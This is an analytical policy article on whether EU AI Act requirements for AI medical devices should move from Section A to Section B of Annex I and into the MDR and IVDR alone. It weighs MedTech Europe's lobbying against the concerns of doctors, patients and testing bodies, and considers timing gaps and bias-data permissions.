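In a joint opinion on 20 January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor accepted a wider permission in principle, but asked legislators to restore the condition that processing be "strictly necessary". The Commission had softened this to "necessary". The final Article 4a restores the stricter wording and keeps all three safeguards. Manufacturers can already use the article to prepare for the high-risk duties.

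### What would still matter in Section A?

If medical devices stay in Section A, the request on substantial modification would matter most. Manufacturers have to consider whether a change is substantial with every significant software update, and Article 96 sets no deadline for the Commission's guidelines on it. They would also need to know whether Article 60 limits the length of their clinical studies, and how much of their existing risk management the Commission will accept. The definition of "safety component" would matter only for some AI built into hardware.

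The single application would be useful only for laws in Section A, because Article 28(8) does not cover those in Section B. The device revision could add the missing procedure to the MDR and the IVDR, but the Commission's version would also move both regulations to Section B.

Article 4a lets manufacturers use sensitive data to check for bias, but some could lose this permission if the device rules moved from Section A to Section B. Article 2(2) does not include Article 4a among the provisions that apply to high-risk systems under Section B. Unless legislators provided otherwise, the maker of a class III diagnostic tool would lose the permission, while the maker of a simple class I app would keep it.

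## Should AI requirements for medical devices sit in the device rules alone?

By spring 2026, MedTech Europe wanted legislators to move the MDR and the IVDR from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so that the high-risk duties would apply to manufacturers only through the device rules. The Omnibus did not do this, but the revision of the device rules still could.

### When the request appeared

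In its August 2025 paper, MedTech Europe asked for more time and for AI Act terms that match the device rules. Matching terms matter most if the Act continues to apply to devices directly. The association did not ask for AI requirements to be moved into the device rules alone. The Commission proposed that move in its device revision of 16 December 2025, four weeks after publishing an Omnibus that left devices in Section A. MedTech Europe's statement of the same day, *Revision proposal is first step towards fixing Europe’s complex Medical Devices* (2025), discussed certificates, innovation pathways, governance and diagnostics, but did not mention AI.

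By March 2026 the association was making the request explicitly, telling the Commission that only Section B would fully solve the problem of designating notified bodies. On 13 March, the day the Council adopted its negotiating mandate, it posted the *Joint industry statement on the AI Omnibus* (2026), in which MedTech Europe, Digital Europe and 44 other associations complained of overlapping rules for products that existing safety laws cover. In April Alexander Olbrechts, the association's director for digital health, wrote an article mainly about the move to Section B.

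In June, MedTech Europe (2026) wrote that it had advocated a sectoral approach, in which the device rules would contain the AI requirements, "from the very beginning". That fairly describes its position in the negotiations between Parliament and Council, which began in spring, but it does not fit the August 2025 paper, unless a request for matching definitions counts as a sectoral approach. The Commission's December proposal probably made it seem realistic to ask for more.

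### One product under both designs

In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, Olbrechts (2026) gave the example of a company developing AI pathology software that detects cancer. The company must already demonstrate clinical validity, monitor the product after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. Olbrechts argued that a separate conformity pathway for the AI would repeat that work without adding a meaningful check for patients.

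Olbrechts placed the software under the MDR. Software that analyses tissue samples would normally fall under the IVDR, probably in class C, but it needs a notified body under either regulation. The table shows how the software is treated under the current law, the Commission's device revision, and that revision with the amendments MedTech Europe wanted in May 2026.

| | Section A (current law) | Section B (Commission) | Section B (MedTech Europe) |
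|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the software? | A notified body for devices, also designated under the AI Act | A notified body for devices that meets the AI-related requirements in Article 31 of the AI Act | The same as under the Commission's version |
| Where do the AI requirements come from? | Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, from 2 August 2028 | Commission acts under the device rules, "where needed" | A delegated act, due within 12 months |
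| Must the company check its training data for bias? | Yes | Only if the Commission requires it | Probably, once the delegated act applies |
| Must the hospital assign competent staff to oversee the software? | Yes, under Article 26 | Not under the AI Act | Not under the AI Act |

The separate pathway in Olbrechts's example does not exist in the current law, which already combines the two assessments. The company would normally deal with one notified body under all three versions.

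Section A does add requirements. The company would have to show, for instance, that its training images sufficiently represent the patients whose samples the software will read, and that a pathologist can oversee the result. Its notified body would also need the additional designation. These requirements are a real burden, but they don't involve a second assessment. The choice between the sections mainly determines who writes the AI requirements and when they become binding.

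### The case for Section B

*MDR/IVDR Revision*, MedTech Europe's position paper of 5 May 2026, makes the argument most fully. It says that device law has covered medical software, including AI, for decades, and that the AI Act's additions created "overlaps and points of friction". The best evidence for this is that device law and the AI Act differ over "substantial modification". If the Commission wrote the AI requirements into the device rules, it could use the vocabulary that manufacturers and notified bodies already know.

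MedTech Europe also argues that assessors should judge AI risks in their clinical context. Olbrechts gave the example of continuous glucose monitors, saying the risk to the patient is "inseparable from the device". A wrong reading can lead to a wrong insulin dose whether the fault lies in the sensor or the algorithm, so it makes sense to assess them together. But a device notified body would also assess them together under Section A. The argument is also weaker for discrimination, because a monitor could have an acceptable balance of benefit and risk overall and still be less accurate for one group of patients.

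MedTech Europe also expects safer oversight, because companies would report incidents with AI devices to the authorities that supervise all other devices. The AI Act already provides for most of this. Article 74(3) makes the device authorities responsible for AI in devices unless a Member State chooses otherwise, and Article 73(10) limits separate AI incident reports for devices to breaches of fundamental rights obligations.

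MedTech Europe wrote that the Section B approach "has already proven successful" in other safety-critical sectors, citing aviation, where the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) builds AI requirements into its existing airworthiness framework. It is early to call this a success, because the AI Act's requirements will apply to aircraft manufacturers only when the Commission adopts rules under aviation law.

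The two sectors also differ in who certifies their products. EASA, a single EU agency, certifies aircraft designs itself, while dozens of notified bodies certify devices under the supervision of national authorities. MedTech Europe called this system "fragmented" in December 2025 and criticised the Commission for failing to propose a single governance structure. An approach that works with one regulator may work less well with dozens of assessors, particularly while the AI requirements are still unwritten.

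### The May 2026 amendment

The Commission's version of the move allows it to set AI requirements for devices but does not require it to. MedTech Europe wanted a new Article 5(8a) in both the MDR and the IVDR that would require the Commission to adopt a delegated act within 12 months of the revision's entry into force. The act would amend Annex I of each regulation, which lists the general safety and performance requirements for devices (and is unrelated to Annex I of the AI Act).

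A new recital 23a would explain that the purpose is for the device rules to reflect the relevant AI Act requirements consistently, avoid duplicate obligations for manufacturers and keep the existing conformity assessment intact.

The amendment is narrower than what the association had described a month earlier. Olbrechts wanted requirements "explicitly reflecting Chapter III, Sections 1, 2 and 3" of the AI Act, but Article 5(8a) refers only to Section 2, which covers the system itself. Leaving out Section 1, on classification, has little effect because Article 6(1) applies to Section B products anyway. The more important omission is Section 3, on companies and users. Manufacturers already have similar duties under the device rules, but hospitals have no close equivalent to Article 26.

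The pathology company would therefore have to design its software so that a pathologist can oversee it, but the AI Act would not require the hospital to provide a pathologist trained in that oversight. Amending Annex I of the device rules would not easily fix this, because that annex regulates products, not the organisations that use them.

The drafting also leaves the Commission some discretion. The first paragraph says the Commission "shall" adopt the act, but the second begins "Where the Commission adopts such delegated act" and says its measures "should" reflect only the "relevant" requirements of Section 2. The text sets no date for manufacturers to comply, although Olbrechts had asked for "clear application dates", and no consequence if the Commission misses its deadline.

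### Would there be a gap?

The German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer, 2026) wrote in July that if legislators insist on moving the AI requirements into the device rules, the change must not take effect before specific rules for AI devices are in force. Otherwise, the AI Act would stop covering devices before its replacement applied, leaving a period of legal uncertainty and weaker patient protection.

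MedTech Europe acknowledges the risk. Olbrechts wrote "We share that concern" and urged the Commission to move quickly. A month later, the association responded with the 12-month deadline, which would shorten the gap but probably not close it.

If the revision entered into force on 1 January 2028 and immediately moved devices to Section B, the high-risk duties due on 2 August 2028 would never start for devices. The Commission would have until 1 January 2029 to adopt the delegated act, after which Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object under the device rules. If the Commission took until the deadline, the new requirements would arrive in April 2029 at the earliest, eight months after the AI Act's would have started. Any transition period for manufacturers would lengthen the delay.

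On this schedule, the revision would have to enter into force by about May 2027 to avoid a gap. That looks unlikely, because Parliament planned to vote on its position only in early 2027 and would still have to negotiate with the Council. In the meantime, only the device rules would protect patients.

The doctors' condition would close the gap completely. It also covers rules on the operation of AI devices, which Article 5(8a) leaves out. But it might require manufacturers to comply with the AI Act from August 2028 and then switch to new requirements a year or so later, which is a serious burden for an industry that has not finished its last transition. Legislators could reduce that burden by having the Commission prepare the delegated act before the revision enters into force.

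### Do the device rules cover bias and human oversight?

Olbrechts wrote that the MDR and the IVDR already require manufacturers to address the risks of their technology, "including software and algorithmic systems". This is true in general terms, but MDCG's guidance lists data governance and human oversight among the requirements the AI Act adds. The European Patients' Forum (EPF) asked legislators to ensure that simplification does not weaken oversight of AI.

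The association concedes most of this point in its own amendment, which would have the Commission write these subjects into Annex I. That would be unnecessary if the device rules already covered them. After the move to Section B, the AI Act's requirements would not bind device makers directly, so Olbrechts was wrong to claim that AI devices would "remain fully subject to the relevant requirements in the AI Act". Whether patients kept the same safeguards would depend on the delegated act.

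### How much should the Commission decide?

Parliament and the Council negotiated the AI Act's requirements line by line. If medical devices were listed in Section B, the Commission would rewrite those requirements for devices, and Parliament and the Council could only object to the result or revoke the Commission's power to do so. The Bundesärztekammer was concerned that this could allow lower requirements.

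National governments have doubts about delegating powers to the Commission in the device revision more generally. The Council of the European Union's progress report of 5 June 2026, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), records that delegations questioned several of the Commission's new powers to amend definitions, tasks and annexes. Those powers were under legal scrutiny. On AI, however, some delegations wanted to add to the proposed powers to set device-specific requirements.

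MedTech Europe's amendment partly answers the objection by making an optional step mandatory, but it does not limit what the Commission may leave out of the act. Listing the subjects the act must cover, such as data governance and human oversight, would better support the association's statement that the move "does not amount to deregulation".

### Who gains from more testing?

The testing industry has opposed the move most persistently. TÜV-Verband represents German testing and certification companies, some of which run notified bodies for devices. In a July 2026 press release, *Medizinprodukte*, it objected that the revision of the device rules would largely abolish unannounced audits and reduce other controls. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, published on 30 September 2026 as EU health ministers met, it warned that devices could leave the AI Act while attention was on that revision.

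MedTech Europe answered the general criticism by saying that notified bodies would still carry out annual audits and approve substantial changes in advance, and could still withdraw certificates. It said unannounced audits would continue in proportion to risk. On AI, Olbrechts supported investing in notified bodies and setting specific criteria for designating them, because not all of them have the necessary expertise.

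Both sides have money at stake. Manufacturers pay for assessments and would save money with fewer requirements to document. Testing companies earn fees from the same assessments. Lobbyregister's *Überarbeitung der Medizinprodukteverordnung MDR 2017/745/EU* (2026), TÜV-Verband's entry in the German parliament's lobby register, lists the defence of independent third-party testing among its aims. The doctors' objection is harder to attribute to self-interest, since hospitals and medical practices would have fewer duties if devices left Section A.

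Moving to Section B would not by itself stop notified bodies from assessing the pathology software. Other parts of the revision would reduce their work more, by lowering the risk class of some software and reducing audits. TÜV-Verband's warning about independent testing therefore applies more strongly to those changes than to the move.

### What legislators decided in the Omnibus

Parliament's position of 26 March 2026 supported the move. Olbrechts praised it for keeping the safeguards while leaving their assessment to the notified bodies that already check devices. The Council wanted devices to stay under both sets of rules.

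MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) describes how the association lobbied for Parliament's version. It approached Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and the Member States' ambassadors to the EU together with DIGITALEUROPE and COCIR, which represents makers of medical imaging and health IT. The deal of 7 May moved machinery, but not medical devices, to Section B.

The association attributed the machinery exemption to "sustained pressure from Germany". Its use of the word "exemption" is awkward for its own case, because two days earlier it had insisted that the same move for medical devices was not deregulation. Legislators may have treated the two sectors differently because the device revision already gave them another chance to decide on devices.

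The deal did give manufacturers Article 2(13), which requires the Commission to specify where equivalent product rules can limit the AI Act's duties. MedTech Europe called this "a potential mechanism", which understates the provision because the Commission has to act.

For the pathology company, Article 2(13) could remove overlapping duties on quality management, technical documentation and part of risk management. It is unlikely to remove the duties on logging or human oversight, because the device rules have no clear equivalent. This would address the complaint about duplication fairly closely without leaving a gap in the requirements, but the industry would still not have a single set of rules. Article 2(13) also covers only Section A, so it would no longer serve a purpose for devices if they moved to Section B.

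### The device revision since May 2026

On the day of the deal, MedTech Europe called the device revision "the critical vehicle" for its unresolved concerns. The prospects in the Council of the European Union were better than the Omnibus result suggested. In its June progress report, the Council noted that several delegations supported limiting how far the AI Act applies to devices, to create one framework. These delegations were not a majority, but their support was notable a month after the Council's negotiators had kept devices in Section A.

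In Parliament, the public health committee leads on the file, and the internal market committee gives an opinion. The rapporteur, who drafts Parliament's position, is Oliver Schenk, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party. IDF's *Simplifying the EU medical devices framework* (2026) reported on 20 July that Schenk had published a draft report. The same month, Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Neufassung der EU-Medizinprodukteverordnung* (2026) suggested that negotiations with the Council could start at the end of the year.

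Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that the health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026. On the same day, TÜV-Verband accused the committee of missing a chance to improve patient safety and warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. This criticism suggests that the committee kept some form of the move, but it is unclear whether the committee attached a deadline or a list of required safeguards.

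The committee's vote does not change the law. The full Parliament still has to endorse a negotiating position, and the Council needs its own, before the two can agree on a final text.
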